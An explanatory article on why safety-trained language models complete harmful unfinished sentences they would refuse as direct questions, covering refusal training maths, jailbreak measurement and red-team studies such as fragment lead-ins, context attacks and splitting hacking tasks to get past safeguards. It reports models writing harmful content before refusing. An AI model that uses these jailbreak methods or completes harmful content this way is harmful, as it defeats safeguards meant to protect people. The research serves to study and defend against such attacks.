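# Why Safety-Trained Language Models Complete Implied Content They Would Refuse If Asked Directly

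## How language models learn to continue text and to refuse requests

A large language model is a program that predicts how a piece of text continues. The companies behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT start with such a model and train it further to answer questions helpfully and refuse requests for harmful content. Refusal training works much better on some wordings than on others. A chat model will usually decline to explain how to break into a stranger's email account, but it may complete an unfinished sentence on the same subject.

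Kim, Park and Choi (2026), in *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*, measured this contrast on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They gave the models 210 harmful questions, first as complete questions and then as unfinished sentences. Every model produced harmful text more often for the unfinished sentences. Many of the models eventually refused, but they tended to finish the sentence first.

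The plain question is a stated request because it names the content it asks for. The broken-off sentence never asks for the restricted content, but its natural continuation is that content, so it is an implied request. Much of the puzzle arises because a model learns to continue text long before it learns to refuse anything.

### Predicting the next token

Models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the first and largest stage of training, the model works through a huge body of existing text. At every position it assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, and the training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, gives the standard loss, the quantity that training tries to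 make small. For a text of *T* tokens it is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

where *x*ₜ is the token at position *t* and θ stands for the model's parameters. If the model gave the true next token a probability of one half, that token adds about 0.69 to the loss. If it gave the token one chance in a hundred, the token adds about 4.6. Nothing in the formula refers to truth, usefulness or harm. A model that has gone through only this stage is a base model.

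The program uses the same predictions to generate text. The model computes probabilities for the next token, and the program picks one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the model produces a special token that marks the end or the program reaches a length limit. Engineers call the process autoregressive because each prediction depends on the preceding text, including the model's own output. A base model processes that output in the same way as text a person typed.

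Lambert gives a harmless example of the result. Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta, received an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It supplied George W. Bush, then continued with an executive order, a deadline in a gambling law and some facts about the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a chat model built on the same base, gave the name and the dates of office in two sentences and stopped. So finishing a user's sentence is often what a good assistant should do. A base model can respond less usefully to a complete question than to a fragment. If asked for the capital of France, it may well continue with a list of more questions about capitals.

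Continuation pressure here means the raised probability of text that follows on, in grammar and topic, from what is already there. When Kim and colleagues gave complete harmful questions to Llama-3.1-8B, a base model without safety training, it ended the text almost at once, so its measured rate of harmful output was zero. The same model kept writing when the sentence was unfinished. Some of the difference in how models respond to questions and fragments therefore exists before they are trained to refuse.

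### Three ways to teach refusal

Safety fine-tuning is the later training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests or answer them safely. It usually takes one or more of three forms.

In supervised fine-tuning, developers pair harmful prompts with well-written refusals and train on the pairs with the same next-token loss as before, except that the prompt is usually masked. Lambert explains that masking limits the loss to the reply, so the model does not learn to imitate users. The model learns to predict each token of the refusal, given the prompt and the refusal up to that point. Because every token it is trained to predict is part of a refusal, it gets no practice at breaking off a harmful answer it has already begun.

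Reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback works on whole replies. People, or another AI model, compare pairs of replies to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a reply and returns a single number. The chat model then writes its own replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes the tokens of high-scoring replies more probable. A refusal or a safe answer to a harmful prompt should score highly, but the reward model only estimates what the raters would have preferred. If the chat model is optimised hard against that estimate, it will learn to produce replies that the reward model wrongly scores highly.

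For that reason, developers usually add a KL (Kullback–Leibler) penalty, which grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model, normally a saved copy from before this stage of training. To calculate it, they take replies that the current model writes, divide each reply's current probability by its probability under the reference model, and average the logarithms of these ratios. Making a reply likely when the reference model gave it a very low probability therefore adds a large penalty, even if the reply is good.

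Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, uses the same kind of comparison but skips the separate reward model. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, write its loss for safety training with a harmful prompt *x*, a refusal *r* and a harmful answer *h*. For one such example, with the reference model written as "ref", it is

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(r \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(r \mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(h \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(h \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

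The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets the balance between ranking the two replies correctly and staying close to the reference model. The loss falls when the refusal becomes more probable relative to the harmful answer. Since the probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, every token in both replies affects the loss, and training pushes toward higher probabilities for the refusal's tokens and lower ones for the harmful answer's. The push is strongest on pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order. However, Lambert notes that the probability of both replies often drops, with the harmful one dropping further. The lost probability goes to text that appears in neither reply and that no one has vetted.

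Supervised training and DPO both train the model on every token of a refusal, but Lyu and colleagues argue that it learns mostly from the first few, because a base model can already predict the rest once it has the opening. This would explain shallow safety alignment, in which safety training mainly changes the start of a reply.

### Where the user stops and the reply begins

A chat model still receives a single stream of tokens. The software formats this stream as a conversation using a chat template, a fixed pattern of special markers wrapped around each message. One marker opens the user's turn, another closes it, and a third opens the assistant's turn. The model continues the text from that last marker, so a chat reply is also a continuation of a document.

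When a user asks a complete question, the sentence ends where the template marks the end of the user's turn. When the user leaves a sentence unfinished, the template still marks the end of the turn, but the grammar allows the sentence to continue. The first token of the reply could then reasonably be the next word of the user's sentence, the start of a separate answer, or the start of a refusal. Anyone running an open-weight model can also leave out the template, in which case neither the grammar nor a marker separates the user's unfinished sentence from the model's reply.

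Kim and colleagues ran two chat models both ways. The table gives the share of prompts that drew output their judge scored as harmful.

| Model | Chat template | Complete questions | Unfinished sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | no | 32.9% | 57.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | yes | 16.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | no | 24.3% | 32.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | yes | 42.4% | 65.5% |

For the Llama model, the template removes nearly all of the gap. The remaining 1.5 percentage points could easily be chance, because with 210 questions a rate near 17% is uncertain by about five points either way. For Qwen, the template makes everything worse and widens the gap, and it is unclear why. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) removed the template piece by piece and also found that the effect of removing the role labels, or the whole template,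 depended on the model. The blurred boundary matters, but these results don't support a simple rule that a template protects.

### What an attack success rate measures

The percentages in the table are attack success rates, the most common measure in this field. Researchers give the model a set of harmful test prompts, and a person, another AI model or a simple program judges whether each reply contains harmful content. The rate is the share of prompts that produced a reply judged harmful. It depends heavily on how the researchers measured it, as well as on the model.

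A jailbreak is any prompt that gets a safety-trained model to produce content its training should have made it withhold, and its measured success rate depends most on how the replies are judged. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data. The success rate was 96.0% when a program counted every reply without a stock refusal phrase, but 2.7% when an AI judge checked whether the reply was specific and convincing. Of 50 final replies the researchers examined from one model, 31 only translated the request back into English.

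Kim and colleagues had four judges score one set of outputs from the Llama model, comparing complete questions with one type of unfinished sentence. Their main AI judge rated 32.9% of replies to the complete questions as harmful, and 63.3% of replies to the fragments. The rates were 24.8% and 47.1% for human raters, and 5.7% and 18.1% for OpenAI's automatic moderation service. The rates also depend on the cut-off, which was generous. The main judge scored each reply from 0 to 1, and they counted any score above zero as a success, although the judge's instructions describe scores up to 0.2 as free of harmful content. In a separate check, raising the cut-off to 0.5 lowered the rate from 26.4% to 13.8% for questions and from 38.4% to 25.0% for fragments, so the gap narrowed only from 12.0 to 11.2 percentage points.

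Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) complain in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that there is no agreed standard for the length of the model's reply. Some researchers cut the model off after a fixed number of tokens, and others limit how much the judge reads. Beyer and colleagues would rather let the model finish. If models given an unfinished sentence tend to complete it before refusing, a short cut-off records only the harmful fragment, while a longer one also records the refusal, and judges may well score the two differently.

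Most prompt sets hold between 100 and 500 prompts, which limits the precision of the measured success rate. Beyer and colleagues calculate that 75 successes in 150 prompts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 42% to 58%. The content of the prompts also affects the measured rate. On 200 unsafe prompts from XSTest, a public test set, the Llama model produced harmful output for 59.0% of the complete prompts, far above either of its figures for complete questions in the table.

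The number of attempts can matter more than all of this. Chat software normally picks each token partly at random, so the same prompt can draw a refusal once and an answer the next time. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of *K* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. A prompt that works one time in a hundred will work at least once in 90 tries about 60% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 plainly worded harmful requests to Llama 2-7B-Chat, 100 times each, without using any attack. Their AI judge flagged at least one reply as harmful for half of the requests. Some of those flags may be errors, since more replies give the judge more chances to be wrong, but refusal is evidently probable rather than guaranteed.

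Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two such rates can be compared only if both accurately estimate the same well-defined quantity. They draw a parallel with medicine, where nobody would compare two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under the old one. Studies of jailbreaks often make similar comparisons.

A comparison within one study is more reliable when the model, questions and judge stay the same. Kim and colleagues rely on this when they say that any bias in their judge affects complete and unfinished prompts equally, but it may not. Beyer and colleagues compared two widely used judges on more than five million replies and found that their disagreement varied with the attack, by up to 25%. The second half of a sentence is also a different sort of text from an answer to a question, so a judge may be biased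 differently on each. The human raters provide better support for the finding, because they also saw a gap of 22 points.

Researchers disagree about why models complete implied content they would refuse if asked directly, and about what developers should do about it. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed that safety training competes with language modelling and instruction following, so a model can fail to refuse when those objectives favour continuing. It also proposed mismatched generalisation, in which a model understands many kinds of input that its safety examples never covered. Implied requests could be one of these. Another view is that the model predicts what an assistant character would write, so it refuses only where a refusal fits the character and the scene. As for the remedy, one view is that developers should have the answer judged for harm instead of the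 request.

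## What an implied request is and how often models complete one

To imply something is to communicate it without stating it. People do this all the time, so a useful assistant has to understand what they imply. Four kinds of implication matter for refusals, and harmless examples show how they work.

The simplest implied request is an unfinished sentence. "The best way to get red wine out of a tablecloth is" doesn't ask for anything, but its wording means that a method should come next, phrased to fit after "is", where an apology would not.

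Some prompts leave the reader to work out what they refer to. The question "What is the capital of the country that hosted the 2016 Summer Olympics?" doesn't mention Brazil or Brasília, so the reader has to identify Brazil before answering. When a harmful request is written this way, the restricted subject may first appear in the model's reply.

A presupposition is a claim that the speaker takes for granted. Someone who asks why the museum moved its late opening to Thursdays assumes that it did, and anyone who gives a reason accepts that assumption. Loaded questions about a group of people work the same way, since anyone who answers one directly accepts the insult it presupposes.

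Context can also give an innocent question a harmful use. On its own, "How do you peel tape off wrapping paper without tearing it?" is a question about crafts. But if a child asks it just after writing that the birthday presents are in the wardrobe and the birthday is on Saturday, the reader can tell that the child wants to open the presents early.

A refusal is ungrammatical only as a continuation of the unfinished sentence. The museum, Olympics and wrapping-paper questions are all complete, so a model could answer any of them with "I'd rather not help with that." Continuation pressure could therefore explain a lot of what models do with fragments but much less of what they do with complete questions, and models may complete implied content for more than one reason.

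### Encoded and ambiguous requests

Implied requests differ from encoded ones, such as a harmful question in a cipher or in a language with little training data, though studies of jailbreaks often group the two. An encoded request still names the restricted content, and everyone who decodes it correctly gets the same sentence. The tablecloth example contains nothing to decode, and a reader who understands every word of it still has to supply the answer.

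Ambiguous requests are harder to separate from implied ones. "Which cleaning products should I never mix?" could come from a parent or from someone who wants the fumes. A good reader who has only that sentence has reason to stay unsure, whereas a good reader of an implied request settles on one meaning. This difference affects what counts as a mistake. Refusing the question about cleaning products is usually over-refusal, which means refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Completing a plainly harmful sentence is a mistake because the request isn't ambiguous.

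The line between the two is blurry, mostly for requests that depend on context. The child might be wrapping a present for a brother, and saying so would cancel the implication. People can't cancel a stated request like that without contradicting themselves. A developer who wants a model to act on implications therefore has to accept that it will sometimes misread them.

### Complete and unfinished questions

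Models don't refuse every stated request either. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 recent models from six families and had an AI judge sort the 3,200 replies. The models complied in 21% of replies, fully in 17% and partly in 4%. Because models sometimes say they are refusing and then answer anyway, the judge checked whether each reply carried out the explicit request, regardless of what the model said it was doing. That test is awkward to apply to implied requests, which have no explicit wording to check a reply against. Researchers who study them usually score the reply for harm instead.

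Researchers were giving models unfinished sentences before ChatGPT. For *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues collected 100,000 sentence openings from web text, had base models such as GPT-2 continue them, and scored the results with an automatic toxicity classifier. The models sometimes produced abuse even from openings that the classifier rated as harmless. Those openings implied nothing abusive, so a harmful continuation does not always complete an implied request. The abuse in these cases came from what the models had learned about web text in general.

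The implication is much stronger in Kim and colleagues' July 2026 study. Their 210 questions cover seven areas of harm, including fraud, malware and invasions of privacy, with 30 in each. They tested six open-weight models: two sizes of Google's Gemma 3, two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B in its base and chat versions. Another Gemma model was the judge. Most of the unfinished versions of the questions broke off after one of nine types of lead-in, a short phrase that sets up what comes next.

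The fragments kept the words of the question, including those that name the harm, so the model only had to infer that it should supply the answer. This is a mild case of implication. The study therefore tests how models respond to unfinished sentences. It doesn't test whether they miss harm that a prompt never names, as they might when they have to work out a reference.

Kim and colleagues found that the gap between complete questions and fragments persisted with the cut-off at 0.8, near the top of their judge's scale. At that cut-off, the rates were 9.2% for complete questions and 17.5% for fragments, so the gap is unlikely to consist of borderline cases. The gap also appeared on XSTest, where the Llama chat model's rate rose from 59.0% for complete prompts to 75.1% for unfinished ones.

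### When the refusal comes

Kim and colleagues studied the tendency to finish the sentence before refusing by measuring how many tokens a model wrote before its refusal began. Refusals began later for fragments than for complete questions, and later still when an added instruction discouraged the model from ending its sentence.

An earlier workshop version of the work, *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Language Models* (Kim, Park and Choi, 2025), gives numbers for this pattern. It separates replies that were harmful throughout from replies that began with harmful content and then turned into a refusal. The table compares complete questions with fragments whose lead-in sets up a method.

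| Model | Complete: harmful, no refusal | Complete: harmful, then refusal | Fragment: harmful, no refusal | Fragment: harmful, then refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 0% | 0% | 70% | 3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 7% | 5% | 46% | 13% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 6% | 3% | 41% | 26% |
| EXAONE-3.5-2.4B | 8% | 5% | 32% | 21% |
| Qwen3-4B | 1% | 2% | 12% | 30% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 1% | 0% | 4% | 26% |

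The base model almost never refused. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta built on that base, still began with harmful content for about two thirds of the fragments, but it then refused in well over a third of those cases. For Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, most of the harmful openings were followed by a refusal. Safety training evidently enabled these models to refuse fragments, but often only after they had begun writing harmful content.

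The value of a late refusal depends on what the model wrote before it. A single sentence may contain only a vague hint or the key fact, and in a chat window the user has already read it by the time the model refuses.

The rates in this table don't match those in the 2026 paper. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave some harmful content for 9% of complete questions in this table and 32.9% in the 2026 paper, although the question sets have the same size and categories. The lead-ins and some of the models also changed between the two papers. Each paper is good evidence for the gap between complete and unfinished questions, but their rates aren't directly comparable.

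### Some lead-ins make models safer

Whether leaving a sentence open makes a model less safe depends on the lead-in. In the 2026 results, lead-ins that set up a method or a series of steps produced harmful replies most often. Those that mark what follows as hypothetical or as a correction produced them less often than the plain question did. The average for fragments includes these safer types, so it understates how often the riskiest types produce harmful replies.

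Kim and colleagues suggest that fragments succeed when a refusal would sound wrong as the next words. This explanation fits lead-ins that have to end in a method, because a refusal would break the sentence. It also fits corrections, after which a speaker can easily refuse. But it doesn't fit lead-ins that announce a sequence, which nearly doubled the Llama chat model's rate even though a refusal could follow them grammatically as a new clause. Perhaps a fragment's success depends on the sort of text that usually follows it, since lists of instructions follow announcements of a sequence far more often than refusals do.

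Their account of the protective types is more speculative. They propose that a hypothetical lead-in distances the model from the harmful act, and that a correction prompts the model to reconsider. Yet in their appendix's description of the nine types, they present hypothetical framing as a way around refusals, in line with earlier work on fictional scenes. Because their explanation could have covered either result, it isn't worth much until someone tests it on a new prediction. The finding is still useful, because any theory that an open sentence is enough to defeat safety training has to explain why these open sentences didn't.

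Kim and colleagues also conclude that recent models resist better, for both complete questions and fragments. The workshop table partly supports this. Gemma-3-4B gave a harmful reply with no refusal to only 4% of the fragments, against 46% for Gemma-2-2B, which is a generation older and half the size. If late refusals count as failures, the rates are 30% and 59%, which means much of the improvement consists of refusing after the harmful sentence. The trend also depends on the prompt format. With chat templates, the newer Qwen3-4B did far worse than the Llama chat model on both kinds of prompt. Since the models also differ in developer and training data, a comparison of six can't establish that age explains the differences.

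### How a specialist context changes the answer

Implication can come from context as well as from unfinished sentences. The best measurements of the effect of context come from *Into the Gray Zone* (Hung, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which tested three models on eight harmful topics, each time after a short conversation about a research paper. The paper discussed came either from the same field as the harmful question or from a different one. Another model scored each reply from 0 for a complete refusal to 1 for full compliance, and the researchers averaged three runs.

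Replies were generally more harmful when the paper matched the question. For one biological topic, the matching paper led to scores between 0.78 and 0.96 across the three models. There were exceptions, and with only eight questions, one unusual topic can change the overall result. But the pattern is hard to explain by conversation length or academic tone, because the conversations with mismatched papers were also long and academic.

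The researchers used a single paper about AI safety research for all eight topics, and it produced scores about as high as the matching specialist papers did, or higher. They think that models learn to associate expert discussion with legitimate purposes, and that safety researchers legitimately discuss almost every kind of harm. This seems plausible, and it would mean that the models are drawing an inference about the user, as a reader does with the child and the wrapping paper, except that here the inference makes the request look more innocent than it is.

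These prompts state the harmful question in full, so they are not implied requests. The study shows that context can change how a model treats a stated request, though it compares one context with another rather than context with none. It is relevant here because context changes how readily the model answers even when there is no unfinished sentence to complete.

In a separate test on Qwen3-8B, Hung and colleagues looked at attention weights, which determine how much a model draws on each earlier token. The weights on the sensitive words stayed high when a direct harmful question followed a long academic discussion, but fell when the researchers reworded the question to fit the discussion. This suggests that wording and context have different effects, although attention weights are only a rough guide to what a model uses.

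Hung and colleagues then built an attack from these observations, with success rates between 93% and 100% on seven leading models. Those rates are for an attacker who tries many versions of a question and keeps the most harmful reply. When the researchers allowed only one version per attempt, the rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 fell from 93% to 54%. Neither number measures how often an ordinary user would get a harmful answer in one try.

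### What production models have been shown to do

Most people use assistants that run on a company's servers, often with separate filters that check inputs and outputs. Evidence on how these systems handle implied requests is thin. Kim and colleagues gave fragments to two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o. Average harm scores for the nine types of lead-in ran from 0.052 to 0.095 for GPT-3.5-turbo and from 0.017 to 0.041 for GPT-4o, all within the harmless range of the judge's scale. They report no matching scores for complete questions, so these figures can't show a gap between fragments and questions. Their attempts with Claude and other GPT models mostly ended early because the companies' safeguards cut off the replies.

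Developers publish their own safety tests in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's November 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5 has a separate section on evaluations of ambiguous contexts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, from September, includes ambiguous prompts in its test set, but the harmful-request results give no separate figure for them and don't compare a stated request with an implied version of the same request. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Anthropic therefore tested a production model on this comparison, and it remains unclear whether the assistants most people use have such a gap, or how large it is.

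Some of Anthropic's reported results bear on the question indirectly. Across 16 policy areas and seven languages, Fable 5.1 gave harmless replies to 94.67% of clearly harmful single prompts without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places before a conversation. With the system prompt from Anthropic's own chat service, the figure was 99.53%. In many of the failures, the model refused the explicit request and then gave related practical details, the reverse of the order Kim and colleagues found. In one case, it declined to give a drug dose but went on to describe how to inject more safely. A refusal at the start of a reply therefore doesn't guarantee that the rest is safe, although Anthropic grades such replies strictly, and many of them discouraged drug use, so some readers would call them good answers.

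Anthropic's reviewers also read longer conversations in which a simulated user gradually moved toward something harmful. They found that the model sometimes helped before it had established what the user wanted, and that it was somewhat more easily swayed than its predecessor by framings that made a harmful request look legitimate, such as calling it an academic exercise. This fits what Hung and colleagues measured, though the reviewers didn't report how often these patterns occurred.

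The closest thing to a comparison of stated and unstated goals comes from Trajectory Labs, an outside company that spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1's safeguards against hacking. The safeguards blocked requests that stated the objective. In ten sessions, the testers got useful pieces of work by asking for tasks that Anthropic's policy allows, without revealing the target or the goal. Six of those sessions produced no working attack, and the other four produced one only with help from a second, weaker model. But these requests didn't imply anything harmful. A careful reader could not have inferred their purpose, so a model can hardly be faulted for missing it.

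### What an explanation has to fit

The experiments so far leave any explanation with several facts to account for:

- The gap between complete questions and fragments already exists in a base model with no safety training.
- Chat models complete fragments that name the harm openly, so hidden subject matter can't be the only cause.
- Many chat models refuse once the sentence is over. They haven't lost the ability to refuse, and the explanation has to cover the delay.
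- Some lead-ins make harmful replies rarer than the plain question does, and refusal training on a few types of lead-in carries over poorly to others.
- Changing the activity of a small set of neurons linked to ending or continuing a sentence changes how often models refuse.
- A specialist context makes models more willing to answer complete, stated questions, where grammar gives no reason to continue.
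- The chat template nearly removes the gap for one model and widens it for another.

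## The view that continuing text and refusing are competing objectives

Developers train a chat model to meet several objectives with the same parameters, and some prompts bring those objectives into conflict. Wei and colleagues started from this conflict in their 2023 competing-objectives argument. If they are right, a model may detect that an unfinished sentence is heading toward harmful content and finish it anyway, because a refusal would score badly on all its other training objectives.

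### From several objectives to a harmful answer

Wei and colleagues studied the leading chat models of early 2023, which developers had trained to predict text, follow instructions and avoid restricted content. One reply can usually satisfy all three objectives. When a user asks a plainly worded harmful question, a polite refusal is fluent text, avoids restricted content and doesn't ignore any instruction the developers wanted the model to follow.

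Some prompts rule out this easy solution because any refusal would either be very improbable as text or disobey an instruction that looks harmless. An unfinished sentence makes a refusal improbable because a refusal would not complete it grammatically. Wei and colleagues used fully stated requests and added an instruction to each. One kind fixed the opening of the reply so that a refusal would be an odd way to continue, and another prohibited the wording that refusals normally use.

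The model can't satisfy every objective at once, and Wei and colleagues think it often fails to meet the safety objective. In their account, the model follows the added instruction because developers penalise it for refusing harmless instructions. Following it makes the reply begin as an answer. An answer seldom turns abruptly into a refusal in ordinary text, so the model finishes the answer.

Instruction-following training may also directly reward models for completing fragments. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, OpenAI's predecessor to ChatGPT. Some of its training prompts gave only the start of a story, and OpenAI asked the people rating replies to infer what the user wanted. OpenAI also put helpfulness first during training when a request might be harmful, and asked raters to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness only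 in the final evaluation.

Wei and colleagues conclude that larger models won't solve the problem, because they trace it to the training objective rather than to the size of the model or dataset. Their example is InstructGPT's objective, which adds to the reward a KL penalty and a term that rewards the model for still predicting ordinary text well. The model therefore scores lower for departing from what it learned earlier, even while it learns to refuse. Wei and colleagues describe the KL penalty as a distance from the base model, but OpenAI measured it from a copy that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning and behaved somewhat like an assistant. This makes the pull toward the base model less direct than they suggest. Wei and colleagues think a full solution may require teaching human values from the first stage of training.

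The claim about scale is compatible with a larger or better-trained model striking a different balance between the objectives. With one popular role-play prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to 97% of requests, GPT-4 to 75% and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 to none. But Claude also refused a harmless request in the same role-play format.

### The comparisons on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3

Wei and colleagues paired each kind of added instruction with a control that kept the format but removed the conflict with refusing. They used 32 harmful requests, adapted from the safety tests of OpenAI and Anthropic, and labelled the replies by hand. They counted any on-topic answer as harmful, whatever its quality.

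| Prompt | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3% | 0% |
| Reply must open in a way that suits an answer | 22% | 0% |
| Reply must open in a neutral way | 6% | 0% |
| Rules exclude the usual wording of refusals | 25% | 16% |
| The same rules, reversed | 0% | 0% |

On GPT-4, the opening that suited an answer worked for seven requests and the neutral opening for two. If the choice of opening made no difference, a gap of that size would turn up about one time in seven. The rules about wording worked for eight requests and the reversed rules for none, a gap that chance would produce about one time in 200. However, the reversed rules encouraged the model to refuse, so the plain request, which worked once, is a fairer baseline.

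Claude v1.3 fits the argument less well, because dictating the opening of its response had no effect, although the rules about wording did. The argument can explain this if Anthropic's training rewarded refusals more heavily in that format, but it didn't predict the result. When an instruction only restricted the writing style, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 22% of requests and Claude to 25%. Claude was therefore vulnerable to some conflicts of this kind, although there was no control for that instruction.

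Both models are now several generations old, so the rates are of historical interest. Wei and colleagues call their evidence indirect because they could not inspect either model's training or internals. The comparisons show that the wording of an added instruction mattered, at least on GPT-4, but they don't establish that the pressure came from the training objective, which the claim about scale depends on.

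### What the KL penalty trains a model to do

The KL penalty makes it possible to state the conflict exactly. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard result. Let *p*₀(*y*|*x*) be the probability that the reference model gives reply *y* to prompt *x*, let *r*(*x*,*y*) be the reward for that reply, and let *b* be the weight of the penalty. For each prompt, training looks for the probabilities *p* that maximise the average reward minus the penalty:

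$$\sum_y p(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) \; - \; b \sum_y p(y \mid x) \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)}$$

Since *r* equals *b* times the logarithm of exp(*r*/*b*), the two sums combine into one:

$$-b \sum_y p(y \mid x) \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)\, \exp(r(x,y)/b)}$$

The denominators don't add up to one, so they aren't yet probabilities. Let *Z*(*x*) be their sum over all replies, and let *p*\* be the probabilities that result from dividing each of them by *Z*(*x*). The expression then becomes

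$$b \log Z(x) \; - \; b\, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on *p*. The KL divergence in the second is never negative, and it is zero only when *p* and *p*\* are the same. The best possible choice is therefore

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, p_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{b}\right)$$

The ideal trained model multiplies the reference model's probability for each reply by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the trained model as the result of a belief update, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. On this reading, a reply that the reference model strongly favors can remain likely even when the reward clearly counts against it.

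Now sort the replies into those that continue with the harmful content and those that refuse. Suppose, to keep things simple, that all replies of one kind earn the same reward. Dividing one probability by the other cancels *Z*(*x*), and taking logarithms gives

$$\log \frac{p(\text{continue} \mid x)}{p(\text{refuse} \mid x)} = \log \frac{p_0(\text{continue} \mid x)}{p_0(\text{refuse} \mid x)} - \frac{r_{\text{refuse}} - r_{\text{continue}}}{b}$$

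The left side, the trained model's log-odds of continuing over refusing, equals the reference model's log-odds minus the reward gap divided by *b*. Continuation pressure can raise the reference model's log-odds, while safety training works through the reward gap.

The same result applies to direct preference optimisation. Rafailov and colleagues derived its loss by rearranging the formula for the optimum, and β in that loss is the same quantity as *b* here. The method has no separate penalty term for a developer to remove, but the reference model still influences the trained model.

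### A worked example

Suppose refusing gets a reward 3 points higher than continuing, and *b* is 0.5. The reward gap divided by *b* is 6, so training divides the odds of continuing by *e*⁶, or about 403.

If the reference model continues a complete harmful question 80 times for every 20 refusals, its odds of continuing are 4 to 1. Training divides those odds by 403, to about 0.01 to 1, so the trained model continues about 1% of the time. If the question is instead written as a fragment that makes refusal very improbable as text, the reference odds might be 999 to 1. The reward model still scores the refusal 3 points higher, so training again divides the odds by 403. That leaves odds of about 2.5 to 1, and the trained model continues about 71% of the time.

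This can happen even when refusing earns more reward. To refuse every time, the model would have to raise the probability of refusing from 0.001 to 1. The penalty for that is 0.5 times the natural logarithm of 1,000, or about 3.5 points, which is more than the 3 points it would gain. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that developers usually spread the penalty across the tokens of a reply and add the reward at the end. Most of the penalty for refusing would then fall on the first few tokens of the refusal, which are the hardest to predict.

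Reducing the reward gap produces a similar failure. If the reference odds are again 80 to 20 but the reward gap is 0.5 instead of 3, as if the reward model had barely detected that the prompt was harmful, training divides the odds by only about 2.7, and the model continues about 60% of the time. Refusal is no less probable as text than before, so the failure comes from the weak training signal, as mismatched generalisation would predict.

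A researcher can't tell which of these happened from an attack success rate of 60% or 71%, but might be able to by changing the weight of the penalty, as the last column of this table shows.

| Case | Reference odds of continuing | Reward gap | Continues, *b* = 0.5 | Continues, *b* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete question | 80:20 | 3 | 1% | under 0.01% |
| Refusal improbable as text | 999:1 | 3 | 71% | 0.6% |
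| Harm barely recognised | 80:20 | 0.5 | 60% | 35% |
| Harm not recognised | 80:20 | 0 | 80% | 80% |

Halving the penalty almost eliminates the failure caused by competing objectives. It helps much less when the reward model barely detects the harm, and not at all when the reward gap is zero. This pattern doesn't depend on the specific numbers used here, which are invented.

Developers could also widen the reward gap. At odds of 999 to 1, a gap of about 5.7 would bring the rate back down to 1%. But a reward model that favours refusals this strongly may also favour them for harmless fragments, which would increase over-refusal. Korbak and colleagues describe a stricter target, which gives forbidden text a probability of zero and leaves all other text in its original proportions. With that target the reference odds no longer matter, so starting from a language model doesn't make competition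 unavoidable, though someone still has to specify which text is forbidden.

Kim and colleagues found that many models finish the harmful sentence and then refuse, so real replies don't fall neatly into two groups. The formula allows for this, because a refusal that starts a new sentence is more probable as text than one that interrupts a clause. If raters also gave such replies nearly as much reward as an immediate refusal, the best policy under the penalty would often be to finish the sentence before refusing. Whether raters were that lenient probably varies by developer.

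### Forbidden words as a harmless test

Researchers can create the same kind of conflict without harmful content by banning the word that correctly completes a sentence. In *Forbidden Facts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) gave Meta's Llama 2 chat models the start of a factual sentence, such as one about the state where the Golden Gate Bridge stands. A standing instruction asked for a truthful one-word answer and banned a particular word. The banned word was the right answer, California, in some prompts and a wrong answer, such as Florida, in others, so only some of the bans conflicted with answering truthfully.

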